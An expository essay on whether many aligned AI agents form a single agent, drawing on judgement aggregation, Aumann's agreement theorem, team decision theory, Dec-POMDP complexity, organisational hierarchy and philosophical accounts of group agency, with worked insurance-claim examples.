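The panel of three shows why. Let P be "a burst pipe caused the damage" and Q be "the policy was in force". Two agents accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". Under anonymity and systematicity, the group must treat propositions with equally many supporters the same way, so it accepts all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must, by completeness, accept "P and Q" while denying P and denying Q. List and Pettit extend this argument to every odd number of members. For even numbers,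 they construct a case in which "P and Q" and its negation have equally many supporters, so the group must accept both or neither.

A better-known impossibility theorem, by the economist Kenneth Arrow, concerns groups whose members rank options differently. List and Pettit (2004) compare the two theorems in a companion paper. In a perfectly aligned collective, every member ranks outcomes the same way, so the group can adopt that ranking and Arrow's problem disappears. List and Pettit's problem remains because it concerns judgements about what is true.

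Real groups avoid inconsistent judgements by giving up one of the requirements. They can vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows, which violates systematicity. They can let one member decide, which violates anonymity. They can talk until their views have enough structure for majority voting to work. For example, if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no, the majority will always agree with the member in the middle, whose views are consistent. Or they can accept a proposition only if more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members support it, where *k* is the number of questions. For the three questions about the cellar, that means at least 67 votes out of 100. This keeps the accepted judgements consistent but may leave some questions undecided.

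Alignment makes these compromises easier to accept. People demand an equal vote partly to protect their interests, whereas an aligned agent would let another member decide unless it expected worse decisions. Likewise, someone on a human panel who wanted the policyholder to get the money would argue for a vote on the premises, whatever its merits. Aligned agents could choose between the methods by calculating how often each goes wrong.

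Suppose each agent judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both conditions hold, the panel pays in 80% of cases when it votes on the premises, but in only 70% when it votes directly on payment. If just one condition holds, the panel wrongly pays in 9% of cases when it votes on the premises and in 7% when it votes directly. Voting on the premises is therefore better if wrong refusals are the main worry, and the agents' shared goal already determines how bad wrong refusals are compared with wrong payments.

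### Whether aligned agents would keep disagreeing

List and Pettit take the members' judgements as given, but ideal reasoners might not disagree for long. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two agents cannot "agree to disagree", in the sense that they must assign the same probability to an event if three conditions hold. They must have a common prior, which means that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. They must update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Their current probabilities for the event must also be common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

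To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that the handler puts the probability of a burst pipe at 80% and the auditor puts it at 30%. In every situation that their public information leaves possible, the handler's evidence leads it to 80%. The probability of a burst pipe given only the public information is an average over the evidence the handler might have, so it must also be 80%. The same reasoning about the auditor gives 30%. But the two agents have the same prior and public information, so they must get the same answer. At least one must change its mind before their opinions can become common knowledge.

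The theorem does not require a shared goal, but a shared goal helps agents meet its conditions. Aligned agents with a common prior can trust each other's stated probabilities. If the handler reports 80%, the auditor can infer that the handler has seen strong evidence of a burst pipe and revise its own estimate.

But they can agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose a policyholder owns two cellars and has insured one. The handler knows that the photographs of the damage show the first cellar but not which cellar is insured, while the auditor knows that the first cellar is insured but not which one the photographs show. Each initially thinks the missing fact is equally likely to concern either cellar, so both put the probability that the damaged cellar is insured at 50%. They would learn nothing by repeating this number to each other, but if they told each other the facts they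 know, both would be certain that the damaged cellar is insured.

Instances of one model probably come closer to a common prior than people do, since they share weights and tend to judge the same file the same way. But language models are not ideal Bayesian reasoners, and two instances can reach different answers from the same evidence because of differences in wording or random variation. Aumann's theorem therefore gives reason to expect less disagreement in an aligned collective, but it doesn't justify leaving out a procedure for settling disagreements.

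### Acting on pooled probabilities

The discursive dilemma arises because the agents answer yes or no. List and Pettit set aside degrees of confidence, which offer another way to avoid the dilemma. Suppose agent 1 gives the burst pipe 90% and the policy 30%, agent 2 gives them 30% and 90%, and agent 3 gives both 90%. If each agent treats the two conditions as independent, their probabilities that both hold are 27%, 27% and 81%. Averaging these figures gives the panel 70% for each condition and 45% for both together, which is consistent. The panel should refuse if a wrong payment is as bad as a wrong refusal, but if a wrong refusal is twice as bad, it should pay, because 45% is above the one-third threshold for paying.

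Some well-known theorems seem to rule out this solution. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) consider groups that combine their members' beliefs and values separately and then choose the option with the highest expected value. They require that the group adopt any belief its members all share, and that it never choose an option when some members prefer another and the rest are indifferent. They prove that only a dictatorial procedure for beliefs, in which the group always adopts the same member's probabilities, can satisfy these requirements.

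*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the source of the problem with two gentlemen considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is 85% sure that he will win. A duel is therefore worth 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 to each, and both want to fight. If they averaged their probabilities, each would have a 50% chance of winning, and the duel would be worth −2 to each. A group that averages its members' beliefs must therefore reject a choice they unanimously favour. Mongin (2016) calls such agreement "spurious unanimity", since the members agree about what to do only because their disagreements about values and facts cancel out.

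This cannot happen to a perfectly aligned collective. If all members agree on the value of every outcome, the expected value of an option under their averaged probabilities is the average of their individual expected values. An option that every member considers better is therefore also better for the group. Simple averaging meets all of Hylland and Zeckhauser's requirements without a dictator, so their theorem applies only to procedures that must also work when values differ.

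Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* considers an insurer who asks a panel of experts to rank possible versions of a new policy and wants to combine their rankings into one. Under the strongest requirement of respect for unanimity, and some technical assumptions, a combined ranking is possible only if the experts have identical probabilities or identical utilities. Perfectly aligned agents have identical utilities, because perfect alignment covers gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes. Weaker requirements lead to a form of dictatorship, but a dictator over values would do no harm in an aligned collective, where everyone has the same values.

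But a shared goal does not determine how to combine the probabilities. Suppose a burst pipe or groundwater caused the cellar damage, or the policyholder staged it. Before seeing any evidence, the handler and the auditor both give these three explanations probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. The handler's photographs then count strongly against groundwater, and the auditor's records count just as strongly against a burst pipe.

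| | Burst pipe | Groundwater | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Auditor | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Ordinary average | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Geometric average | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |
| Both sets of evidence | 39% | 39% | 22% |

The ordinary average takes the two agents back to where they started. The last row shows what they would conclude if they shared their evidence, assuming the two sets are independent given the true cause. Each has found a reason to doubt one innocent explanation, so together they should be more suspicious than either is alone. Suppose an investigation costs 1 and is worth 8 if the damage was staged. Neither agent would investigate on its own, since 10% of 8 is less than 1, but with all the evidence the investigation is worth 1.76. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, call such cases "complementary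 ignorance". Aligned agents can therefore all prefer the wrong action if they have not shared their evidence.

Ordinary averaging also gives different results depending on whether the group averages before or after learning something new. If a survey now rules out groundwater, the handler's probability that the damage was staged rises to 11% and the auditor's to 50%, for an average of 31%. If the group instead updates its earlier average, it gets 18%. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows that a geometric average avoids this. It multiplies the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the example, this gives 26% in either order. Dietrich proves that, under fairly mild conditions, only geometric averaging of beliefs lets a group both maximise expected value and update by Bayes' rule. The drawback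 is that the group may overrule a unanimous preference even when its members have identical values. Before the survey, the group would put staging at 15% and investigate, although both members put it at 10% and had decided against investigating. Investigating is the right decision in this case, but it would be a mistake if both agents had based their 10% on the same evidence.

### Whether a procedure for settling facts is an institution

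To get its facts right, a collective should therefore have its members exchange evidence where they can, not just verdicts or probabilities. Often there will be too much evidence to exchange, or members will interpret it differently, so the collective also needs an agreed way to combine their opinions and decide when to stop discussing and act. Agreement is not a safe signal to stop, because in some experiments teams of AI agents gradually moved towards agreeing on a false account.

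Milgrom and Roberts would probably call such a procedure an institution. They argue that no contract can cover everything, so business partners agree in advance on procedures for making decisions and settling disputes when something unforeseen happens. In their view, markets, firms and other arrangements differ mainly in these institutions. An aligned collective could do without the parts of an institution that restrain self-interest, such as penalties for lobbying, but it would still need those that settle honest disagreements.

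One could object that a single person also has to reconcile a photograph with a groundwater map, and doesn't need an institution to do it. Whether this objection holds depends largely on whether the members keep their own opinions. If the panel votes on the premises and decides to pay, agent 1 may still believe that the policy had lapsed, but it has to process the payment anyway. A rule that gets agents to act on a judgement they don't share does what an institution does in a human organisation. But a developer could also build a system in which combining the evidence changes what every process believes, so that none of them dissents. That would be more like one agent making up its mind. Even a rule that leaves members disagreeing may help to make the group an agent in its own right, because List and Pettit's conditions for group agency include a way of keeping the group's judgements consistent.

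## What separate information does to agents with one goal

Perfectly aligned agents would pool all their evidence if doing so took no time or effort. But messages take time to write and read, and sometimes an agent has to act before a message can reach it. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied what a group loses because of these limits, in works such as *Team Decision Problems* (1955). *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) explains that members of an organisation usually control different actions, have different information, and have different goals. Marschak and Radner studied the case where the members share one goal, and called such a group a team.

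### The theory of teams

Each member of a team may see only part of the situation, *s*. Member *i* observes *y*ᵢ and chooses an action by a rule, *a*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ). All members receive the same payoff, *u*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, *s*), so they all want the set of rules with the highest expected payoff.

A single agent in the team's place would see all the observations and choose all the actions, so each action could depend on every observation: *a*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ). This agent could ignore the extra observations and do what the team would have done, so on average it does at least as well. The difference between the two expected payoffs is how much the team loses by being many agents instead of one.

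In Pratt and Zeckhauser's account of how a team would work in practice, a central authority considers what each member might observe and specifies in advance which messages and actions should follow from each observation. The members carry out this plan because they want the same result as the centre. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, imagine a systems engineer who programs a set of computers to run an economy, with limited capacity for communication and calculation. That picture fits AI agents better than employees, who, as Groves pointed out, may have other objectives.

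Besides perfect alignment, team theory assumes that the members agree on how likely each situation is and that they calculate the best plan without effort or error. A real collective with one goal could therefore do worse than such a team, but it could not do better with the same information.

### A choice between two repair firms

Suppose two of the insurer's claims handlers each receive one claim, which is equally likely to be large or small. Each must immediately send its policyholder to one of two repair firms, North or South, without knowing the size of the other claim. A firm gives a discount if it gets both jobs, but it cannot manage two large ones. The handlers therefore want to choose the same firm unless both claims are large.

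| Handler 1's claim | Handler 2's claim | Right choice | Result if both always choose North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Same firm | Right |
| Small | Large | Same firm | Right |
| Large | Small | Same firm | Right |
| Large | Large | Different firms | Wrong |

In abstract terms, each handler sees one random bit and answers with one bit, and they succeed if their answers differ when both bits are 1 and match otherwise. Always choosing North succeeds 75% of the time, and no plan does better. A better plan would have to be right in all four cases. Handler 1's choice for a small claim would then have to match both of handler 2's choices, so handler 2 would choose the same firm whatever the size of its claim. Handler 1 would also have to choose that firm for a large claim, to match handler 2's choice for a small one. But then both handlers would choose the same firm when both claims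 were large, which is wrong.

Every plan therefore fails in at least one of four equally likely cases, so agents running on ordinary computers can succeed at most 75% of the time. Tossing coins doesn't raise this limit, because a randomised plan's success rate is an average of the rates of the fixed plans it mixes. Physicists study the same problem as the CHSH game, because two players who share entangled particles can win it about 85% of the time without communicating.

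A single agent that saw both claims would always choose correctly. Because the handlers are two agents, they choose correctly only 75% of the time, even though they have the same goal, trust each other completely and have made the best possible plan.

A one-bit message closes the gap. Handler 1 tells handler 2 whether its claim is large and always chooses North. Handler 2 chooses South if both claims are large and North otherwise. If a right choice is worth 100 to the insurer, this message is worth 25 on average. If waiting for the message would cost more than 25, for example because a cellar is filling with water, the handlers should act without it and accept occasional mistakes.

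The handlers also need different roles. If each told the other the size of its claim and both then followed handler 2's rule, they would both choose South when both claims were large, and would be back at 75%. Two instances of one model could easily make this mistake, because they tend to reason the same way. Somebody has to assign the roles, or the instances need some difference, such as a serial number, that they can use to assign the roles themselves.

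Separate information causes no loss if the members' decisions don't affect each other. Without the discount and the limit on large jobs, each handler could choose a firm for its own claim and the pair would do as well as a single agent. The loss depends on how much one member's best action varies with what another member has seen.

### How much members need to tell each other

Ui notes that more information is always better in a team but can do harm in a group with conflicting goals. A team can ignore what it doesn't need. But Groves and Radner argue that exchanging all information will probably not be worthwhile if the organisation is at all complex and communication and calculation use any resources.

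In their model, several managers each run an enterprise and know its local conditions. A resource manager knows how much of a scarce resource is available and divides it among them, much as the insurer's regional teams might share a limited number of building inspectors. The resource manager announces a price based on the supply, and each enterprise manager replies with one number, the amount it would want at that price.

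Groves and Radner show that the managers would gain nothing by sending the resource manager everything they know, because this one number already contains all that matters for dividing the resource. Complete communication among all the managers is slightly better, because each could then predict exactly how much they will get. Without it, a manager cannot predict the average demand from the others. With many independent enterprises, this average hardly varies, so the loss from incomplete communication becomes a negligible fraction of what communication is worth.

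The result assumes a particular mathematical form for production and independent local conditions. A storm that floods several regions at once would break the second assumption, and that is when the insurer most needs its inspectors. Still, the model shows that members of a large collective can sometimes act almost as well as one fully informed agent, even though each knows almost nothing of what the others know. The model's prices only convey information. The managers' best decisions would not maximise their own profits at any common price, so the arrangement suits members who don't care about their own profits.

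In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek defended prices by arguing that a central planner could not run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge of local circumstances is scattered among many people, who often cannot put it into words. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens this case in two ways. It turns more local knowledge into data that others can use, and it lets a central decision-maker process more data. One example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters introduced a computer system in the 1980s that told each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples, leaving shop managers to carry out plans they had once made themselves.

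Their model compares two arrangements, one in which headquarters owns the local businesses and one in which the local managers do. Suppose there are *N* managers and headquarters can process information about *K* of their businesses. Joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's investments, such as learning what local customers like, by λ. A manager working alone can realise a share α of their ordinary value. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

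λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With nine managers and α = 0.4, coordination must multiply the value of investments by more than 1.5 if headquarters can process information about all nine businesses, but by more than 4.5 if it can process information about only three.

The term with α reflects a conflict of interest. Managers who own their businesses invest more because they can keep some of the return if they fall out with headquarters. Perfectly aligned agents would invest without this incentive, so only the limit on processing would favour local decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that signals take time to travel, a limit that would remain even if AI made every decision. For example, a rover on Mars has to avoid a rock before anyone on Earth can know the rock is there.

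### Planning over many steps

The two handlers choose only once. To describe members who keep observing and acting, computer scientists use the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of agents, each with its own possible actions and observations;
- a set of states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and everybody's actions;
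- the probability that the agents make particular observations, given their actions and the new state;
- a single reward, shared by all the agents, for each combination of state and actions;
- a number of steps, the horizon.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and actions. Each agent's policy determines its action from its own past observations, and the agents look for the policies that give the highest expected total reward.

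Suppose two agents direct repair crews in different towns for five hours during a flood. Each agent chooses between two options every hour. It makes its first choice without a report, and before each later choice it gets a report that the water is rising or falling. An agent could therefore face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations. A policy picks one option for each situation, so each agent has 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, possible policies. Together the agents have 2⁶², or more than four billion billion, pairs of policies.

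A single agent that received both sets of reports would have even more possible policies, but it would not have to compare whole policies. It could summarise everything it had seen as a set of probabilities for the current state and work out the best action from those. Two agents cannot do this separately, because the best action for the first depends on what the second will do, which depends on reports the first has not seen. The second also doesn't know what the first has seen, so it must act the same way whichever report the first received. A change that improves the plan for one combination of reports can therefore make it worse for another.

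Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein (2002) showed in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* how much harder planning becomes when agents have separate information. Over a limited horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete for one agent and NEXP-complete for two or more. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with problem size. NEXP includes problems for which even checking a proposed solution may take exponentially long. No algorithm can solve every case of a NEXP-complete problem in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NEXP-complete problems are also harder than PSPACE-complete ones, though nobody has proved it.

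Even a single decision can be difficult for a team. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that Radner found a simple solution for cases with normally distributed observations and quadratic costs, but Tsitsiklis and Athans later proved the general problem NP-hard. A single agent only has to pick the best combination of actions given its observations.

All these results concern exact solutions in the worst case. An insurer would be satisfied with a good plan, and developers usually train agents on examples instead of calculating the best policy. But every agent in a Dec-POMDP has the same goal by definition, so the results still show that a hard problem remains when agents share a reward.

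*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) adds messages to this kind of model. If communication is free, the agents can share every observation at each step, and the problem becomes no harder than it is for one agent. If sending messages lowers the team's reward, the worst case is as hard as with no messages, because the agents must also plan when to communicate. "Free" also means that messages take no time and never get lost, and that every agent can take in everything it receives. The supervisor whose context window holds only a tenth of its subordinates' findings therefore does not have free communication, even if sending messages carries no penalty.

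### A coordinator who does not exist

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2013) shows how to treat a team as a single agent without giving its members any more information. It introduces an imaginary coordinator that knows only what every member knows. The coordinator hasn't seen the members' private observations, so instead of choosing their actions directly, it gives each member a rule that links every possible private observation to an action.

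Before the two handlers exchange a message, they have no common information about the claims. The coordinator can only choose a rule for each of them, such as "always North", and the best pair of rules succeeds 75% of the time. Once handler 1 reports a large claim, the coordinator knows this too. It can tell handler 1 to choose North, and handler 2 to choose South if its own claim is large and North otherwise.

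No member has to act as the coordinator, because the coordinator's choice depends only on common information. Every member can work it out separately and get the same answer, provided they have agreed how to break ties. Malikopoulos (2021), in *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures*, proves a similar result about a "manager" who looks for the team's best strategy centrally. Each member solving its own version of the problem arrives at the manager's solution.

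This gives some support to the idea that a perfectly aligned collective is one agent, because it behaves as a single planner with the shared goal would have chosen. But the planner knows less than the members do, and it doesn't know what they are doing at any moment, since that depends on what they have privately seen. The method also doesn't make planning easy. If each member can make one of ten observations and take one of two actions, the planner must choose among 1,024 rules for each member, or more than a million combinations for only two members.

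### Why aligned agents may still need a hierarchy

A hierarchy can arise even among people who all want the same thing, simply because reading and learning take time.

In *The Firm as a Communication Network*, Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) study a firm whose members share one goal but need time to process information. Specialising makes each member faster at handling its own kind of information, but the members must then spend time reading one another's reports. Under certain conditions, the best network is a pyramid, in which each member reports to one other.

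Layers can save time. Suppose 100 claims handlers each write a daily report, and somebody has to combine the reports to detect fraud that involves several claims. If reading a report or a summary takes a minute, one agent needs 100 minutes. If ten agents each read and summarise ten reports at the same time, and an eleventh then reads the ten summaries, the reading is finished in 20 minutes. The ten agents in the middle layer are there to read and summarise, and they supervise nobody. The agents' combined reading time rises from 100 to 110 minutes, and the summaries may leave out the detail that would have revealed the fraud.

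*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) explains layers as a way to reduce how much workers have to learn. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rare ones up to specialists. Suppose the insurer has 80 handlers who each receive ten claims a day, one of which is unusual. It could train all 80 to deal with unusual claims, or it could have them pass these 80 claims a day to eight specialists who settle ten each. Only the specialists would then need the extra training, but two people would have to read every unusual claim.

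AI weakens Garicano's reason for specialists, because a developer can copy a skill to every instance of a model at almost no cost. But larger models cost more to run, so an insurer may still prefer to use a small one for routine claims and a large one for difficult cases. Bolton and Dewatripont's reason depends on reading time, and AI agents also need time to read, even if much less. So if an insurer's AI agents organised themselves into layers, the insurer could not conclude from this that some of them were seeking power over the others.

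### Telling poor coordination from conflicting goals

When a group does badly, an observer may not be able to tell whether its members wanted different things or failed to work together. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a way to separate these causes. In a delegation game, several people each hand a task to their own AI agent, and the agents affect one another's results.

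For example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to each car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces that value by 3 per car on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. They do best together by taking different roads, which gives them an average of 4. Each car would get 6 if it had the motorway to itself, but they can't both have it to themselves. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this gap between what the agents would ideally get and what they can achieve together disappears when they are perfectly aligned.

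They measure collective capability separately. It depends on how far a group improves on the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which no member can do better by changing only its own behaviour. They use the worst equilibrium because even agents with a common goal can get stuck in a poor one, or settle on different plans when two are equally good.

The repair firms illustrate the measures. If each handler chooses a firm by coin toss, they are right 50% of the time. This is an equilibrium because neither handler can improve the result while the other chooses at random.

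| What the two handlers do | Right choices |
|---|---|
| Each tosses a coin | 50% |
| Both follow the best plan made in advance | 75% |
| One tells the other the size of its claim | 100% |

Raising the success rate from 50% to 75% requires an ability to coordinate, and Sourbut and colleagues' measure of collective capability rises from 0 to 1. Raising it from 75% to 100% requires information. Neither this measure nor their measure of alignment reflects the second improvement, because under their definitions agents who gain a shared signal are playing a different game. A pair of handlers that succeeds 75% of the time therefore gets the maximum score for alignment and capability, although a single agent that sees everything would always succeed. Measuring what a collective loses by being split into separate agents requires a comparison with that single agent.

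Sourbut and colleagues also give a reason not to treat nearly perfect alignment as perfect. They construct a series of games in which two agents' preferences become more similar, yet the only equilibrium gets worse, until the loss is almost as large as possible. When preferences are identical, the best outcome is always an equilibrium because neither agent would want to move away from it, but even a small difference can give one of them a reason to.

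They constructed these games to make a point, so the games don't show how often such failures happen. In randomly generated games with about ten outcomes, Sourbut and colleagues found that alignment mattered more than capability. They think this is because coordinating is easy in such small games, which is a reason not to expect the same result for a department of 100 agents.

### Whether faster communication would make many agents one

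One could object that separate information cannot make a collective many agents, because the two halves of a brain have separate information too. The left half receives what the eyes see on the right, and the right half what they see on the left. Around 200 million nerve fibres connect the halves, and nobody concludes from this that a person is two agents. After surgeons cut these fibres to treat epilepsy, patients could be unable to name a picture shown only to the right half, because the left half usually controls speech. This suggests that unity depends on bandwidth, the amount of information the parts can exchange in a given time.

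Team theory supports this objection up to a point. Once the handlers can exchange one bit, they choose repair firms as a single agent would. But the bandwidth they need depends on the task, and they would need far more than one bit to notice that the same damaged carpet appears in photographs from two different claims. A collective could therefore behave like one agent on some tasks and like several on others.

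Bandwidth alone is also not enough. The two copies that both wanted credit for a claim could know everything about each other and still compete for the credit. Even aligned handlers who had exchanged all their information could both choose South.

AI agents today mostly communicate in text, which carries much less information than they process internally. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can convey at most about 17 bits per token. Internally, a small model may represent each token at each stage of processing with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. A direct connection between agents could therefore carry almost 4,000 times as much information per token, though much of it may be useless to the agent receiving it.

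Researchers have started to build such connections. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) paused one model partway through its calculations, combined its internal state with another model's, and let it continue. They reported that this improved results by up to 27% over communicating in text, with less than a quarter of the computation. The tests covered coordination games and reasoning problems. They show that text can be a bottleneck, but they don't show that a large department of agents could share internal states all day without confusion.

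Instances of one model already have the same weights, so they differ mostly in what they have read since they started. A handler can copy its notes into another's context window, but the window eventually fills up. The developer could instead train the shared weights on what all the handlers have learned, as Patel imagines for his "mega-Sundar". Training takes time, and neural networks can lose some of what they knew when they learn new things. Better methods of continual learning may solve this. A summary may also be enough for most jobs, if an instance already has the necessary skills and only needs to know who the customers are and what they want.

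Even if bandwidth became very cheap, agents would not necessarily merge. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm does a job itself when this costs less than buying the work from somebody else. Better communication reduces the cost of coordinating work within a firm, but it also reduces the cost of finding a supplier, explaining the job and checking the result. Whether firms grow or shrink depends on which cost falls further. Telephones and computers have made it much easier to buy services from outside, yet many firms have become larger instead of splitting into networks of tiny contractors.

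The same reasoning applies to minds, if AI systems can read one another's internal states. High bandwidth might produce narrow specialists that depend on others for almost everything, or one enormous mind, and these could turn out to be the same thing. A liver cell gets nearly everything it needs from other cells, much as a specialised business buys from its suppliers, but we see the whole body as one animal. This is speculative, and the comparison leaves out why the cells cooperate. Most of them can pass on their genes only if the body survives. Cancer cells multiply at the body's expense even though the same blood vessels connect them to the rest of it. Bandwidth can bring a collective closer to being one agent only if something else keeps its members' goals the same.

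Even in a perfectly aligned collective with unlimited bandwidth, distance would delay communication between agents. Light takes more than 18 milliseconds to travel from London to New York. This delay wouldn't matter to agents in the two cities that settled insurance claims, because settling a claim takes much longer. But if the agents traded shares, both might buy the same stock before either learned what the other had seen.

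## Tests for when many agents count as one

If the trading agents in London and New York both buy the same stock, they look like two agents. But if they compare records a second later and one of them sells, an observer who sees only their end-of-day holdings might take them for one. Philosophers, computer scientists and biologists have proposed criteria for counting agents that lead to different conclusions about a perfectly aligned collective. Lawyers also have tests for treating several companies as one, but use them mainly to decide who has to pay.

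### Groups that work like agents

List and Pettit, who showed that consistent members can form an inconsistent group, also worked out when a group is an agent in its own right. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), they define agents by how they function, whatever their material. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) gives the three conditions that they consider necessary and jointly sufficient:

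- The agent has representational states, such as beliefs.
- It has motivational states, such as desires or preferences.
- It can process these states and act on them.

List and Pettit think that companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities can meet these conditions as wholes. An insurer, for example, has forecasts of flood damage, a profit target, and procedures for using both to set premiums. When floods become more frequent, it charges more in towns near rivers, even if no employee knows all the reasons for the increase.

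A group agent needs a way to make new decisions as circumstances change. Strangers on a beach who form a chain to rescue a swimmer share a goal and act together, but they are not a group agent if they have no way of deciding what to do when the current shifts. The group must also be reasonably consistent. The panel that accepted both conditions for paying a claim but still refused to pay had no coherent view to act on.

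The same three agents would pay the claim if they voted only on the premises and refuse it if they voted directly on payment. The panel's view therefore depends on its procedure as well as its members' opinions. This is one of List and Pettit's main reasons for calling a group an agent over and above its members. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) explains that List means "agent" literally. Social scientists represent firms, courts and states as goal-directed agents, and List argues that they could not otherwise make sense of what these bodies do.

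If List and Pettit are right, a collective can be both an organisation and an agent. A human insurance company coordinates many people, and on their view the company as a whole also has beliefs, goals and a way of acting on them, while its employees remain agents themselves.

The department of 100 aligned AI agents would meet the condition about goals more easily than a human firm, whose members have to bargain over its goals and may change them within months. But alignment does not give the department beliefs of its own. If the agents keep separate files and have no way of combining them, they have a hundred sets of beliefs. The department becomes a group agent only when it also has a procedure for forming consistent judgements and acting on them.

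Some philosophers deny that any group is literally an agent. Fourie describes an objection by Manuel Velasquez, who argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. In his view, people have real intentions because they have conscious minds, whereas a corporation only behaves as if it had intentions. This objection doesn't help much with counting AI agents, because nobody has established that an individual AI agent has a conscious mind. If it has none, its intentions are "as if" too, and Velasquez's argument implies that neither the individual AIs nor the collective are agents.

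In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) objects that group agents are unnecessary additions to the world. She draws on the anthropologist and developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello. When early humans hunted an antelope together, each took a role and knew that the others had the same aim. People running to the same shelter in a storm, by contrast, each have only their own aim. But the hunters were still only individuals who had synchronised their intentions. If some wanted to hunt hares and others antelopes, and they could not do both, they needed a rule such as majority voting to turn many intentions into one. Spiegel sees no reason to think that applying the rule created a new agent.

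Her objection is plausible for people because everybody knows where one person ends and another begins. With AI it is unclear whether the individuals are instances, sets of weights, or whole systems that combine several models, so someone who insists that only individuals exist still has to say how many there are. A developer might give two jobs to two instances, or to one instance that switches between them, and customers might never notice the difference.

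### A commitment to rational unity

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1997), the philosopher Carol Rovane argues that many human beings could together make up one person, and that one human being could contain several persons. In her view, a commitment to overall rational unity within a rational point of view makes something a single agent.

A rational point of view consists of all the thoughts that an agent considers together when deciding what to do. To achieve rational unity, the agent has to remove contradictions from its beliefs, rank its values, identify its options, and work out which option is best given everything it thinks. Nobody fully achieves this, and Rovane requires only a commitment to achieving it. Someone who notices that she holds two contradictory beliefs, and accepts that she ought to give one up, is still one agent.

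This suggests a way to tell one agent from two. If a handler believes a policy has lapsed and an auditor believes it is in force, they disagree, but neither has made a mistake in reasoning. A single agent that believed both would have made such a mistake. By this test, a collective is one agent if its members treat a contradiction between them as an error in their common thinking, and several if they treat it as a disagreement.

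In later work, she gives the example of her own philosophy department, which had to decide what to require for a doctorate. If the members had voted, a majority might have supported a foreign language requirement for incompatible reasons, and the department could have told its students only that the proposal won. The alternative was to collect everything any member considered relevant and work out together what followed from it. The department would then have had reasons it could give to others and would have to apply consistently in future. For example, if it decided that studying a language was useless below a high level of proficiency, it would have to ask whether the same was true of logic.

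She wanted no requirements except the dissertation, but she could still help the department reason from considerations she would have ignored if the decision had been hers alone. She concludes that some of the thinking in her head then belonged to the department, and that her own point of view shrank accordingly. List and Pettit disagree, because they hold that human beings remain complete individual agents whatever groups they join.

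A perfectly aligned collective already meets part of her standard, since it has no conflicting values to put in order. But its members can hold contradictory beliefs and be content to leave them unresolved. An agent that processes a payment only because the others outvoted it does not share a point of view with them.

Aligned agents have a good reason to keep resolving contradictions, because unresolved ones lead to wrong settlements. But they also have a reason to stop at some point, since comparing every pair of files would take more effort than it was worth. Stopping would not in itself make them several agents, because people also leave many of their own contradictions unresolved for lack of time. The test is how the collective responds when somebody points out a contradiction. Suppose one handler classifies seepage through a cellar wall as groundwater, another classifies the same sort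 of seepage as pipe damage, and a policyholder complains. The department is behaving like one agent if it corrects whichever decision was wrong and applies the result to every member, but like two if the handler just replies that its colleague sees these things differently.

Identical reasoning is not enough for unity. Political philosophers such as John Rawls imagined citizens who separately choose the principles of justice, each reasoning in the same way to the same conclusion. Rovane regards this as at best a limiting case of group agency, because the citizens never need to deliberate together. A hundred instances of one model that had all read the same file would be similar, since any of them could speak for the rest.

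Differences in information give a collective something to deliberate about. During the Manhattan Project, the army wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security, but Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, insisted that they meet to work out what their combined results meant. Rovane thinks they became a single agent by doing so. Separate information prevented the claims handlers from choosing repair firms as one agent would, but on her account agents with separate information can still become one if they are committed to pooling it.

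### Predicting a group as one agent

A commitment is hard to observe, especially in an AI system. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test based on behaviour instead. They call a group a collective agent if we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. Such a group might have no leader, like a school of fish avoiding a predator.

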